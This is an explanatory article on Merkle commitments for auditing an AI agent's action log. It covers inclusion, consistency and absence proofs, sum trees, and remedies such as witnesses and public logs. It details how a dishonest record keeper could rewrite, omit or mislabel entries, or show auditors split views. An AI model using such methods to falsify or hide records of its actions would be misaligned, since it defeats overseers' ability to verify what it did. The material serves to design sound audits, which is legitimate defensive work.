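# Merkle commitments for auditing private records: what a root proves when the audited party supplies it

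## What is a commitment, and what does a Merkle root fix?

A Merkle commitment is a short cryptographic value, called a root, that fixes the contents of a long list of data. Whoever holds the list can publish the root without handing over the list, and can later prove to anyone who has the root that a given item was on the list. The method is named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who filed a patent on it in 1979. Bitcoin uses it, and so do the public logs in which certification authorities list the certificates they issue to websites.

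Auditing is a less settled use. Suppose a firm runs an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to read files, query databases and send email. The firm's systems log each action. An auditor wants to know whether the agent sent anything outside the firm last Tuesday, and the firm answers that it sent one email, to a supplier. The auditor has no reason to take the firm's word and could check the answer against the full log, but the firm won't hand that over because it also contains customer data and internal messages. With a commitment, the firm can disclose a single line and prove that the line comes from a log whose contents it fixed earlier, but the firm under audit also wrote that log.

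The record is the ordered list a party keeps of its own or its system's actions. Each item in the list is an entry, for example one tool call by the agent. The record keeper writes the record and publishes its root. The auditor checks claims about the record without having watched the events.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A cryptographic hash function takes a string of any length and returns a string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a year of logs. If one character of the input changes, the output looks entirely different.

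Auditing depends above all on collision resistance. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) defines it as the infeasibility of finding two distinct strings x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs. But a blind search for one in SHA-256 would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

Second-preimage resistance is a weaker property, which means that nobody given one string x can find a different string with the same hash. It is enough against an outsider who tampers with somebody else's record, but not against a record keeper, who composes the entries and could search for a harmless version and a damning version with the same hash. Haber and Stornetta observed that a person who signs documents has every interest in picking a sound hash function, while a dishonest user of a time-stamping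 service might prefer one whose collisions are easy to find. An auditor should therefore insist on a standard function rather than one the record keeper designed.

A digital signature ties a message to a signer. The signer computes a tag from the message with a private key, and anyone can check the tag with the matching public key. A record keeper that signs a root cannot later deny having signed it. In practice, it signs the root together with the number of entries the root covers, and the signed pair is called a checkpoint. Neither hashing nor signing makes the contents true. Haber and Stornetta stated that neither stops a dishonest time-stamping service from certifying a false date.

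A commitment is a short value that fixes some data, so that nobody can change the data later without detection. People often compare it to a sealed envelope. The committer hands over the envelope now and opens it later, and the recipient checks that the contents match. Cryptographers ask two things of it:

- Binding: the committer cannot open one commitment to two different contents.
- Hiding: the recipient cannot work out the contents before the committer opens it.

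A hash can serve as a commitment. Binding then follows directly from collision resistance, because two valid openings with different contents would be a collision. Hiding is shakier. Nobody can run the function backwards from a hash to its input, but anyone can guess inputs and run it forwards. If the hidden text is one of 500 email addresses, the recipient hashes all 500 and looks for the match. (Record keepers can close this gap with a salt, a random string that they add to each entry before hashing.)

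A commitment also stays binding only until someone breaks its hash function. Haber and Stornetta noted that a payment remains good even if someone later breaks the payment system's cryptography, whereas a broken hash function casts doubt on every time-stamp issued with it. Their example of a reasonably secure hash function, Ronald Rivest's MD4, fell to collision attacks within a few years. They proposed stamping the old certificate again under a newer function before the old one failed. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) corrected this remedy by stamping the document and the old certificate together, since the certificate alone is linked to the document only through the broken hash. A record keeper with years of history would therefore have to hash the entries themselves again, rather than just re-sign the old roots.

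### From a chain to a tree

The simplest commitment to an ordered record is a hash chain. Write H for the hash function and || for joining two strings end to end. The record keeper hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry, hashes again, and so on:

```
c0 = H(r0)
c1 = H(c0 || r1)
c2 = H(c1 || r2)
...
c7 = H(c6 || r7)
```

The last value, c7, depends on every entry and on their order. Haber and Stornetta built a time-stamping service on this idea. Each certificate contained a sequence number, the time, the customer's identity, the hash of the customer's document and linking information from the previous certificate. To back-date a document, the service would have had to insert it into a sequence whose later certificates other customers already held. They concluded that the only remaining fraud was to forge a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger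 would check. A firm that chains its own entries has no customers holding certificates, so it can rebuild the whole chain in private unless it has first placed a value from the chain somewhere it can't change it, a step known as anchoring.

Chains are also slow to check. If trustworthy values appear only once in every N documents, a challenger may have to follow N links to reach one. Bayer and colleagues cut this to about log N steps by arranging the hashes in a tree, and credited Merkle, whose 1980 paper used such trees to authenticate a directory of public encryption keys. They still considered linear linking the most direct method for a laboratory notebook, where the exact sequence of entries matters. They also imagined a company chaining its own accounting records and sending only each period's final value to an outside service that built the trees.

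Take a record of eight entries, r0 to r7, one for each tool call in a short session. Entry r5 is an email that the agent sent to an address outside the firm. The others are file reads and database queries. The Merkle tree over them looks like this:

```
                    root
               /            \
       h0123                   h4567
      /      \                /      \
  h01         h23         h45         h67
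  /  \        /  \        /  \        /  \
h0    h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7
|     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
r0    r1    r2    r3    r4    r5    r6    r7
```

The record keeper works from the bottom up. It hashes each entry to get a leaf, hashes each pair of leaves to get an inner node, and then repeats the pairing until one value remains:

```
h5    = H(0x00 || r5)              (likewise for the other leaves)
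h45   = H(0x01 || h4 || h5)        (likewise for h01, h23, h67)
h4567 = H(0x01 || h45 || h67)      (likewise for h0123)
root  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes placed in front of the input, for a reason given below. Building the tree takes fifteen hashes, and the record keeper publishes only the last.

Now suppose that the firm replaces the outside address in r5 with an inside one. This changes the leaf h5, then h45, whose input includes h5, then h4567, and then the root. The other eleven values stay the same. The root could stay the same only if two different inputs somewhere on the path from r5 upwards produced the same hash, which is a collision. The same reasoning applies to a deletion, an insertion, or a swap of two different entries.

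All this helps only an auditor who has the old root to compare with. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to the software behind certificate logs, warns that a log operator could otherwise tamper with an entry and recalculate the whole tree, leaving no way to detect the change.

### Two details of construction

A carelessly built tree can fail to bind even when its hash function is sound. The main lessons about this come from Bitcoin's tree, which has two faults. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), the specification for certificate logs, describes a construction that avoids both.

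One fault is leaving out the prefixes, which makes h45 simply H(h4 || h5). With SHA-256, h4 || h5 is a 64-byte string. Anyone who hashes that string as an entry gets h45, and the remaining hashes then compute correctly up to the root. An auditor could therefore accept an entry that was never in the record. This may look harmless, because most such strings are gibberish.

The reverse trick is worse. Without prefixes, a record keeper could plant a 64-byte entry made by joining the hashes of two invented entries. Later it could open the planted entry as meaningless data, or treat it as an inner node and produce a valid proof that either invented entry sits below it. This breaks binding without requiring a hash collision. Prefixes prevent the trick because the input to a leaf hash begins with 0x00 and the input to an inner hash begins with 0x01, so the same 64 bytes hash differently as a leaf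 and as an inner node.

Bitcoin has no such prefixes. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, a reference page for Bitcoin developers, describes the resulting weakness, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2017-12842. Computers that download whole blocks (batches of transactions) are safe because they learn how many transactions each block holds, which determines the shape of its tree. Lightweight clients that check only selected transactions are exposed. A forger in Bitcoin must still produce a valid 64-byte transaction, which takes computing time. A log of agent actions that accepted arbitrary bytes would not require even that work. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* documents a live blockchain that was still open to this kind of forgery in March 2024.

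The other fault appears when a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes. Suppose the session had stopped after r5. The six leaves give three nodes, h01, h23 and h45. The last has no partner, so Bitcoin pairs it with itself. A record of eight entries that runs r0 to r5 and then repeats r4 and r5 also produces h45 twice, so both records have the same root. Voight (2012) gave this pattern in *Full Disclosure* when he made the flaw, CVE-2012-2459, public.

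The short list records one email from the agent to the outside address, and the long list records two. A firm whose agent sent the message twice could therefore commit to the long list and show an auditor the short one. This works only if the repeated entries match byte for byte, so a serial number in each entry would prevent it. A signed count of entries in the checkpoint would also prevent it. Still, it is unwise to rely on the log happening to include either safeguard when the tree itself can rule the problem out.

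In Bitcoin, an attacker could take a valid block, repeat some of its transactions without changing the root, and send the result to a victim. The victim's software rejected the altered block as invalid, remembered its hash, and then ignored the genuine block, which had the same hash. Voight withheld the details until at least 80 per cent of the network was protected. The fix rejected blocks with duplicate transactions before storing them, but left the faulty tree construction unchanged. According to Bitcoin Optech, a variation of the bug returned in a 2016 release, and developers found and fixed another in 2023.

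Laurie and colleagues avoid duplicating leaves. They split a list of n entries at k, the largest power of two smaller than n, build a tree over each part in the same way, and hash the two roots together. The number of entries alone therefore determines the shape of the tree. Six entries split into four and two, so the root is H(0x01 || h0123 || h45). Seven split into four and three, and the three split into two and one, so the odd leaf h6 is joined with h45 rather than with a copy of itself.

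### What the record keeper wrote and what happened

Haber and Stornetta described a case close to the auditor's, in which a company handles many documents every day and a few later prove incriminating. If the company had routinely time-stamped every document, it would be too late to alter the incriminating ones by the time it learned which they were. They called such documents "tamper-unpredictable". They also suggested hashing each day's documents into a log and time-stamping only the log, which would reveal whether anyone had since destroyed a document.

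The argument assumes that the company does not know, when it writes a document, what will look bad later. That is plausible for an ordinary memo, but much less so for an AI agent's email to an outside address, because simple software can flag the email before anything is recorded. An auditor can also detect a missing document only if its hash was logged.

There is always a gap between an event and the entry about it. Part of that gap is time. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that if any amount of time may pass between a document's creation and its stamping, the stamp shows only that the document existed by the time it was stamped. They saw a way around this when stamping is part of the event, as with a telephone switch that cannot process the next call without linking information from the last one. Most records of what a system did are not tied to the act in this way.

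Integrity means that entries have not changed since the record keeper committed to them. Completeness means that the record contains every event it should. A root that reached the auditor early enough is strong evidence of integrity but no evidence of completeness. Integrity does not make an entry accurate either. If the firm writes an inside address into r5 before hashing, the root fixes the false address just as it would have fixed the true one. The firm can also leave r5 out and commit to the remaining seven entries, and the root of that shorter record would pass every check that the root of the full one passes.

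## How is a claim checked against a root without opening the record?

The firm has told the auditor that its agent sent one email outside the firm last Tuesday, to a supplier. That answer contains three claims: the email to the supplier is in the record, nobody has altered the record since the firm committed to it, and the record contains no other outside email from that day. Each claim needs its own kind of proof, and some need a different kind of tree.

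Much of the method comes from *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), which considers a log server that nobody trusts. Clients send it events, the server appends them and signs a new root each time, and auditors challenge it to prove that it is behaving correctly. The clients have to be honest only when they add an event. A firm that logs its own agent is both client and server, so some of these guarantees are weaker in its case.

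### One entry is in the record

To prove that r5 is in the record, the firm sends the auditor the entry, its position (5, counting from zero) and the hashes h4, h67 and h0123. Those hashes are an inclusion proof, and disclosing an entry together with its proof is called an opening. The auditor already has the checkpoint for eight entries and works upwards:

```
h5    = H(0x00 || r5)
h45   = H(0x01 || h4 || h5)
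h4567 = H(0x01 || h45 || h67)
root  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

If the last value equals the root in the checkpoint, the auditor accepts r5. The supplied hashes don't need signatures, because this comparison tests whether they lead to the root.

The auditor also has to know the order in which to join each pair of hashes. Laurie and colleagues derive this order from the entry's position. Position 5 is 101 in binary. Reading from the right, a 1 puts the supplied hash on the left and a 0 puts it on the right, so h4 goes on the left, h67 on the right and h0123 on the left. The number of entries also matters, because in a record of six the proof for r5 contains only h4 and h0123. The auditor rejects any position that is not below the number of entries, and any proof with too many or too few hashes.

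As with an altered entry, the firm can't choose the three hashes so that a false entry leads to the same root unless it finds a collision.

An opening fixes an entry's position, so two openings establish the order of their entries. If company policy requires a manager to approve outside emails in advance, the firm can open the approval and the email, and the auditor can compare their positions. The positions show the order in which the firm recorded the two events, which may differ from the order in which they happened.

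The auditor has learned nothing about the other seven entries. The firm said that the agent sent exactly one email, but so far it has proved only that the record contains at least one.

### Nothing earlier has changed

Suppose the auditor collected one checkpoint when the record held six entries and another when it held eight. The two roots look unrelated even if the firm has only added to the record. A consistency proof connects them. In this case it consists of h45, h67 and h0123, from which the auditor rebuilds both roots:

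```
old root = H(0x01 || h0123 || h45)
h4567    = H(0x01 || h45 || h67)
new root = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567)
```

The auditor computes the old root from h0123 and h45, which cover r0 to r5, and the new root from the same two hashes and h67, which covers the two new entries. Both roots must match the checkpoints, and the auditor can check this without seeing any of the eight entries. If the firm had altered r2 after the first checkpoint, the new tree would have a different h0123, and no single value of h0123 could produce both roots.

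The proof is shorter when the old count is a power of two. The root of the first four entries, h0123, is a node of the larger tree, so the firm needs to supply only h4567.

Crosby and Wallach called their structure a history tree. Once a subtree is full, its hash is frozen, because new entries always go to its right. With six entries, h0123 and h45 are frozen, and adding r6 and r7 creates only h67 and the nodes above it. The log server can therefore recompute the root after any earlier entry by treating all later entries as empty. Laurie and colleagues specified essentially the same tree, but without the empty marker that Crosby and Wallach put in the unfilled right-hand side.

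Under Crosby and Wallach's definition of tamper evidence, if two roots pass the consistency check and the server opens the same position against each, both openings must give the same entry. An auditor who has checked that the roots are consistent can therefore discard the older root and rely on the newer one.

If the log's operator knows that nobody will check a particular root, they can go back to an earlier state, append different events and continue from there without being detected. Crosby and Wallach concluded that every root must have some chance of being audited, and they had clients pass each new root to auditors immediately. A firm logging its own agent has no outside clients to pass on its roots.

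### No such entry exists

Now the auditor asks whether the agent has ever written to a competitor called Fox. In a tree in time order, an email to Fox could be at any position, so the firm would have to open them all to prove there was none. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) rates this kind of proof as "impractical" for a log. *Eliminating counterevidence with applications to accountable certificate management* (Buldas, Laud and Lipmaa, 2002) explains that proving an item is absent from an unsorted list requires checking every place, while proving it is present only requires pointing to its place.

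The usual remedy is a second tree, sorted by whatever the auditor wants to look up. Say that the agent wrote to eight people last month, and the firm sorts those emails by recipient:

```
position:   0      1      2      3      4      5      6      7
recipient:  Adams  Baker  Chen   Diaz   Evans  Gupta  Khan   Lopez
```

To show that Fox is absent, the firm opens Evans and Gupta. The auditor checks both inclusion proofs, that Fox falls between the two names alphabetically, and that positions 4 and 5 are adjacent, so no entry for Fox can lie between them. For a name that comes before Adams or after Lopez, the firm opens the first or last entry instead.

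All this assumes the firm sorted the list properly. Suppose the eighth recipient was Fox rather than Lopez, and the firm leaves Fox at position 7. Evans and Gupta are still neighbours, so the proof that Fox is absent still passes. The firm could also open position 7 and prove that Fox is present. Buldas and colleagues found this flaw in trees that other researchers had proposed for lists of revoked certificates.

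A blog post, *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023), distinguishes two standards of security. Weak soundness means that nobody can prove the same item both present and absent, provided the root was computed correctly. Strong soundness extends that guarantee to roots chosen by a cheat. A tree with sorted leaves meets only the weak standard. That may be enough on a blockchain, where many computers work out the root independently and vote on it, but not when a firm computes its own root in private. The auditor might never notice the problem, because the contradiction appears only if the firm opens the supposedly absent record for somebody.

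Checking the order of the whole list would mean opening it. A better solution is to make the order part of what the hashes cover. Buldas and colleagues used a search tree, in which every node v has a key K of its own and a hash that covers this key:

```
S[v] = H(S[left child], K[v], S[right child])
```

The tree places smaller keys to the left and larger ones to the right. An auditor looking for Fox starts at the root and compares Fox with the key there to see which way to go. A proof that Fox is present and a proof that Fox is absent must therefore follow the same route. Buldas and colleagues proved that anyone able to produce both for one root could also find a hash collision. The two proofs start from the same root but end differently, so somewhere along the route two different inputs must have produced the same hash.

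A simple repair for a tree with sorted leaves is to include in each inner node the smallest and largest keys beneath it. In the dishonest list above, the firm would then have to enter a smallest key for the node joining Khan and Fox. If it enters Fox, the auditor can see an overlap with Gupta. If it enters Khan, it can still hide Fox, but it can never open Fox's entry without failing the check.

A sparse Merkle tree avoids sorting. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) defines it as a tree with a separate leaf for every possible output of the hash function, or 2^256 leaves for SHA-256. A key's hash determines its leaf, so the auditor looks up Fox by hashing the name and following the resulting bits down the tree. If Fox is absent, the leaf there is empty, so the proof of absence is an ordinary inclusion proof for an empty value, as iden3, a digital identity project,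 points out. No computer could store that many leaves, but almost all of them are empty, and empty subtrees of the same height share one hash that software can compute in advance. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* recommends a Merkle trie, which works similarly but skips the long empty stretches.

However, hashing scatters names that were next to each other alphabetically. A sparse tree can be used to prove whether the agent wrote to Fox, but proving that the agent wrote to nobody between Evans and Gupta requires testing every possible name in that range.

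Strong soundness prevents the firm from proving Fox both present and absent against one root, but the firm can still leave Fox out of the index while the email to Fox sits in the time-ordered record. Eijdenberg and colleagues called such an index a verifiable map and described a way to tie it to a log. Software builds the map by applying the log's entries in order, and each map root comes with the log root it was built from. The operator also publishes every map root in a second log, so that users can tell whether they have seen the same map as the auditors.

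Somebody has to replay the whole log to check that the map follows from it. Eijdenberg and colleagues expected a few dedicated auditors to do this on everyone's behalf, which is reasonable for certificate logs because they are public. If the record is private, either someone both sides trust has to see every entry, or the firm has to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that it built the map correctly without revealing the entries.

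### These are all the entries of a kind

An auditor usually doesn't know which names to ask about, and would find it more useful to get a list of every outside email, with proof that the list is complete.

The firm can easily prove that it has opened every entry in a run of positions. If the auditor wants entries 4 to 7, the firm opens all four and supplies h0123. The auditor hashes the entries, rebuilds h4567 and the root, and confirms that no position is missing. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, uses subtrees in a similar way. An inclusion proof can lead to the root of a smaller tree over part of the log, and a further proof links that tree to the whole.

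To prove which entries fall in a range of keys, the firm uses the sorted tree and opens every entry in the range, plus one neighbour on each side. A proof of absence is a range proof with nothing in the range, so both need the same protection against false sorting. Events can also reach the log out of time order, so Crosby and Wallach suggested that each node store the earliest and latest times found beneath it. An auditor can then ask for every event from a given hour, regardless of when it reached the log.

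The general technique is called Merkle aggregation. The firm gives each entry an attribute, each inner node combines the attributes of its two children, and the hashes cover the attributes as well as the data. Suppose the attribute is a flag that is 1 for an outside email and 0 for anything else, and a node's flag is 1 if either child's flag is 1. In the eight-entry record, h5, h45, h4567 and the root have a flag of 1, and every other node has a flag of 0.

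The firm now opens r5 with the same three hashes as before, plus their flags. The auditor recomputes the flags along with the hashes and checks that h4, h67 and h0123 all have a flag of 0. Since these cover the other seven entries, r5 is the only entry marked in the record as an outside email. This comes much closer to the firm's original answer, and the auditor has still read only one entry. The tree can stay in time order, so the auditor has no separate index to compare with the record.

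An attribute can also be a value, such as the largest payment beneath a node. An auditor looking for payments above $10,000 can then skip any subtree whose largest payment is smaller. For keywords, Crosby and Wallach suggested Bloom filters, compact summaries that can give false matches but never miss a real one. They tried 86 queries on four million lines of server logs. Queries on exact attributes added little overhead, but 34 of the 65 that used Bloom filters returned more of the tree than the worst case they had calculated for exact queries. The firm also has to choose its attributes when it starts the log. If it didn't flag outside emails then, it can't use this method to answer questions about them later.

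The auditor verifies flags only on the entries the firm opens. If the firm falsely gives r5 a flag of 0, a query for outside emails returns nothing and every check passes. An auditor who opened r5 for some other reason would spot the false flag, but the query would not lead there. Crosby and Wallach acknowledged that an entry's attributes are not guaranteed to be right unless the entry itself is audited, and they assumed that clients would label their own events honestly. Here the firm's software writes both the entry and the label. Crosby and Wallach also noted that their design cannot stop anyone from logging junk, so a dishonest party could hide a real match among false ones.

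### The total is right

Some claims concern amounts, such as how much an agent spent in a month. The best-developed method for checking these comes from cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold money for their customers. After the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014, some firms began offering proofs of solvency. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) describes the aim as showing that an exchange controls enough reserves to settle every customer's account. This requires one proof of what the exchange holds and another of what it owes.

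For the debts, an exchange can use a Merkle sum tree, in which every node carries a total as well as a hash. Take four customers:

```
                  20
              /        \
            8            12
          /   \        /    \
      Ana 5  Ben 3  Cleo 8  Dan 4
```

The hash of each inner node covers both children's sums and both children's hashes:

```
H(0x01 || left sum || left hash || right sum || right hash)
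```

To check her balance, Cleo receives Dan's sum and hash, and the sum and hash of the node above Ana and Ben. She adds 8 and 4 to get 12, then adds the 8 from Ana and Ben's node to get 20, computing the hash at each step. If she arrives at the published root and total, that total includes her balance.

The hash has to cover each child's sum separately. If it covered only the combined sum, the exchange could enter 5 for the node above Ana and Ben, although it owes them 8. It would tell Ana that Ben's side holds 0, and tell Ben that Ana's side holds 2. Both would calculate 5 and accept the result. Hashing the two sums separately prevents this, because Ana and Ben must then receive the same pair of numbers.

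The check must also rule out negative balances. An exchange could invent a customer with a balance of −4 and pair that account with Dan's balance of 4. The two sum to 0, which removes Dan's money from the total, and only Dan's proof contains the negative number. Every customer should therefore reject a proof that contains a negative balance or sum. Some schemes hide the sums for privacy, so the exchange must add a zero-knowledge proof that none of them is negative.

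With these protections, the published total can't be smaller than the combined balances of the customers who check, but it can be smaller than what the exchange owes all its customers. If the exchange leaves Dan out, the other three proofs still work, and only Dan can detect the omission. Suppose each customer has a 5 per cent chance of checking, independently of the others. An exchange that leaves out 100 customers escapes notice about 0.6 per cent of the time, but one that leaves out a single large account escapes 95 per cent of the time. Real exchanges could reduce their chance of being caught by leaving out accounts that nobody has touched for years.

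In *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges*, Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji (2022) examined proof-of-solvency systems in real use and found that several high-profile exchanges had implemented them incorrectly. Some of the attacks exploited weak hashing, including hashes cut down to 8 bytes. An 8-byte hash has 2^64 possible values, so an ordinary computer is likely to find a collision after roughly 2^32 attempts, or about four billion. An exchange that controls part of what goes into each leaf could then show the same leaf to two customers as their own.

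Chalkias and colleagues also blamed a failure to bind data properly. For example, suppose each leaf contains a balance but nothing to identify the customer. If two customers each have a balance of 3, the exchange can include one leaf and show it to both, without needing a hash collision.

More recent designs focus on privacy and proof size. *Short Privacy-Preserving Proofs of Liabilities*, for instance, replaces ordinary hashes with commitments that hide their contents, while the root still commits to the sum of all the leaves. Even with these improvements, a proof of debts does not fully account for a company's finances. Jump Crypto (2022) observed that an exchange may not control the cryptocurrency addresses it claims, and that it has other debts, from salaries to assets pledged as collateral.

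Cryptographers have suggested the same method for other counts, such as a hospital's number of infections, where each patient could check that the total includes their own case. It could work for an AI agent's payments if the suppliers it paid were willing to check, although they would have less reason to do so than a customer worried about losing savings. If the agent read a file inside the firm, there may be nobody outside who knows it did.

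### Every entry obeys a rule

Finally, the firm might claim that every entry obeys some rule, for example that the agent never opened a file in the payroll folder. Inclusion proofs alone can establish this only if the firm opens every entry. Suppose it opens seven of the eight entries and all seven comply. The auditor has only a hash for the eighth, and the hash looks just as random for a payroll file as for any other. The firm could have built the tree with either kind of entry there, and the other seven openings would still have passed.

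Once the firm hands over all the entries, the auditor no longer needs separate proofs. In Laurie and colleagues' procedure, the auditor hashes each entry in order, joins two subtrees whenever they are complete and the same size, and then joins whatever remains. For eight entries, this takes the same fifteen hashes the firm used to build the tree. The auditor compares the result with the root and reads the entries, which is the full disclosure the firm wanted to avoid.

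Opening a random sample takes less work. The firm must commit to the root before it learns which positions the auditor will choose. If 100 entries in a record of 10,000 break the rule, opening 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one entry breaks the rule, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to look for habitual misconduct but not for a single prohibited email.

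If the firm flags each entry that breaks the rule, a flag of 0 at the root means there were no violations only if the firm set every flag correctly. Checking that means checking another rule about every entry. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without opening the record, but the claim still covers only entries in the record, not anything the firm never wrote down.

| Claim | Structure needed | What the auditor learns |
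|---|---|---|
| This entry is in the record | Merkle tree and a count of entries | The entry's contents and its position |
| Nothing earlier has changed | Tree in time order and two checkpoints | The earlier entries are the same in both; no contents |
| No such entry exists | Search tree with keys in its hashes, or a sparse tree | The firm cannot open an entry under that key against this root; whether the index matches the record needs a separate check |
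| These are all the entries in this range | Sorted tree with keys in its hashes, or attributes on every node | The matching entries, with nothing missing if the firm indexed and labelled the rest correctly |
| The total is right | Merkle sum tree with no negative values | The total is at least the sum of the entries that somebody has checked |
| Every entry obeys the rule | The full list of entries, or a zero-knowledge proof | With the full list, everything in the record; with a zero-knowledge proof, that the committed entries comply |

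## What is a root worth when only the audited party vouches for it?

Suppose nobody outside the firm has seen its root before the audit. On the day, the firm hands over a checkpoint for the eight-entry record, opens r5 and supplies the three hashes of its inclusion proof. The auditor hashes upwards from r5 and gets the root in the checkpoint.

The auditor doesn't know that somebody at the firm rewrote r5 the night before, replacing the outside address with an inside one. Call the new version r5′. Only four values in the tree depend on it, and the firm recalculated them:

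```
h5′    = H(0x00 || r5′)
h45′   = H(0x01 || h4 || h5′)
h4567′ = H(0x01 || h45′ || h67)
root′  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4567′)
```

The proof for r5′ consists of h4, h67 and h0123, the same three hashes that would have proved the original r5, since none of them depends on that entry. If the auditor also wants a consistency proof, the firm can make up a checkpoint for the first six entries, date it last week and sign it.

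If every check passes, the auditor knows only that the entry agrees with the root, and the firm supplied both. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a single-author draft for an internet standard, describes a similar weakness in current practice. Firms sign each record of what their AI agents did and keep the signed records in ordinary storage, where an outsider cannot tell "an honest archive from a curated one". If the firm builds a Merkle tree over those records the night before the audit, an outsider still cannot tell.

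The root becomes useful once the auditor has it, because any later change to the record would produce a different root. Anchoring starts this protection earlier, close to the time of the events, because the root leaves the firm's control then instead of at the audit.

### What each remedy adds

The firm's own signature is the easiest addition, but it shows only who issued the root. The firm can sign both root and root′ and put any date on either. If two signed checkpoints later turn up with the same number of entries but different roots, the firm can't disown either one unless it claims that somebody stole its key. Mih's draft allows a log only one signing key at a time, and a firm that changes keys must announce the new key in an entry made under the old one.

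A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority that signs a hash together with the current time. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announces a new version of a public log for software signatures, describes a setup in which the log records the signatures and users fetch timestamps from a separate service. The auditor has to trust the authority not to backdate. Even if the authority is honest, the firm could have had both root and root′ stamped on Tuesday evening and chosen between them at the audit.

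An auditor who has held the root since Tuesday night needs to trust only its own storage. It asks the firm for a consistency proof from that root to the current one, which the firm can't supply if it has changed r5 since then. But somebody has to appoint the auditor before anything goes wrong, because an investigator who arrives after an incident has no old root to compare with.

A public log solves that problem. The firm submits each checkpoint to a log that another organisation runs and anyone can read, so an investigator can look up every checkpoint the firm has registered. Mih points out that firms can't publish private entries, and that registering thousands of entries a day would be slow and expensive. Checkpoints reveal only the size of the record and how often the firm issues them. But the auditor has to trust the log's operator, who could hide a checkpoint or show different readers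 different logs.

Witnesses check a log's checkpoints as well as storing them. Under the specification *tlog witness*, a log's operator submits each new checkpoint with a consistency proof from an earlier one. The witness countersigns the new checkpoint if it extends the last one the witness recorded for that log. The auditor has to trust that the witness is independent and carries out this check. Under Mih's draft, a witness that the firm runs itself is only a "replica" and does not make the log count as witnessed.

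A firm can also put its root in a transaction on a public blockchain. The auditor then doesn't rely on a single operator, but has to trust that nobody controls enough of the network to rewrite its history. A personal blog post, *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, applies the idea to Sigstore's log. Digital Bazaar, which wrote a specification for event logs that use chosen witnesses, lists drawbacks of blockchains, such as heavy energy use in some and concentrated capital in others. A blockchain that only stores roots will store two conflicting ones, and the firm could post the second from an account the auditor doesn't know about.

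| Remedy | What it adds | Whom the auditor has to trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy: the root arrives with the audit | The record can't change after the audit | The firm | Any change before the audit |
| The firm's signature | The firm can't disown the root | The firm, including its care of the key | The firm can sign several roots and choose their dates |
| Trusted timestamp | The root existed by a certain time | The time-stamping authority | The firm can have several roots stamped |
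| Root held by the auditor | No change since the auditor received it | The auditor's own storage | Earlier changes, and roots sent to other auditors |
| Public log | Later auditors can find the root | The log's operator, or the people who check on it | The operator can show readers different logs |
| Witnesses | Each root extends the last one the witness signed | Enough honest and independent witnesses | Changes before the first countersignature |
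| Public blockchain | A fixed date and value without a single operator | Most of the network's computing power or capital | A conflicting root under another account |

Under every remedy, the firm can still rewrite an entry before it sends out the root. Mih calculates this window as the longest interval between checkpoints plus the time a witness takes to respond. If the firm sends a root every midnight, it has most of Tuesday to decide what r5 should contain. Hourly checkpoints cut this to little more than an hour, which gives a manager little time but is still ample for software that automatically flags outside emails. The draft also requires firms to declare their interval in advance, so that a witness can tell when a checkpoint is missing.

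### Two auditors with different roots

Suppose a regulator and an insurer both audit the firm. The insurer already knows about the outside email, but the regulator doesn't. The firm sends the insurer a checkpoint with the original root and sends the regulator one with root′. Both checkpoints cover eight entries and carry the firm's signature.

The firm now keeps two trees. When the agent makes four more tool calls, the firm adds r8 to r11 to both trees and sends each auditor a new checkpoint with a valid consistency proof. The insurer and the regulator each see a record that has only grown, so neither can detect this split view alone.

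If they compare their checkpoints for eight entries, they have all the evidence they need, because the firm has signed two different roots for the same count. Their counts may differ, though. Say that the insurer kept only its checkpoint for eight entries and the regulator kept only the one for twelve. They ask the firm for a consistency proof between the two. Eight is a power of two, so the proof is one hash, covering r8 to r11, which can be called h8-11:

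```
what the auditors compute:   H(0x01 || root  || h8-11)
the regulator's checkpoint:  H(0x01 || root′ || h8-11)
```

These don't match, and the firm can't make them match without finding a hash collision. It will probably send no proof and blame a technical fault. That is suspicious, but it's weaker evidence than two conflicting signatures, so auditors should keep their old checkpoints even after they get a newer one.

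Engineers call this exchange of roots gossip. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* does this for the programming language Go, whose tools check downloaded packages against a public log of their hashes. Go users can upload the latest root their tools hold, and Source Spotter reports whether that root is consistent with the log it has seen. By February 2026, it had verified about 50 million entries in the log.

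The regulator and the insurer may not know about each other, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from comparing what they were given. A contract could exempt checkpoints because they reveal very little about the record.

### How witnesses expose a split view

With a witness, the two auditors don't need to meet. Suppose the firm submits its original root for eight entries and the witness countersigns it. If the firm later submits root′ for the same eight entries, the witness refuses to sign because it conflicts with the recorded root. Under Mih's draft, the witness must treat this as evidence of tampering, never as an error to retry. If both auditors insist on this witness's signature, the firm can give them only one version.

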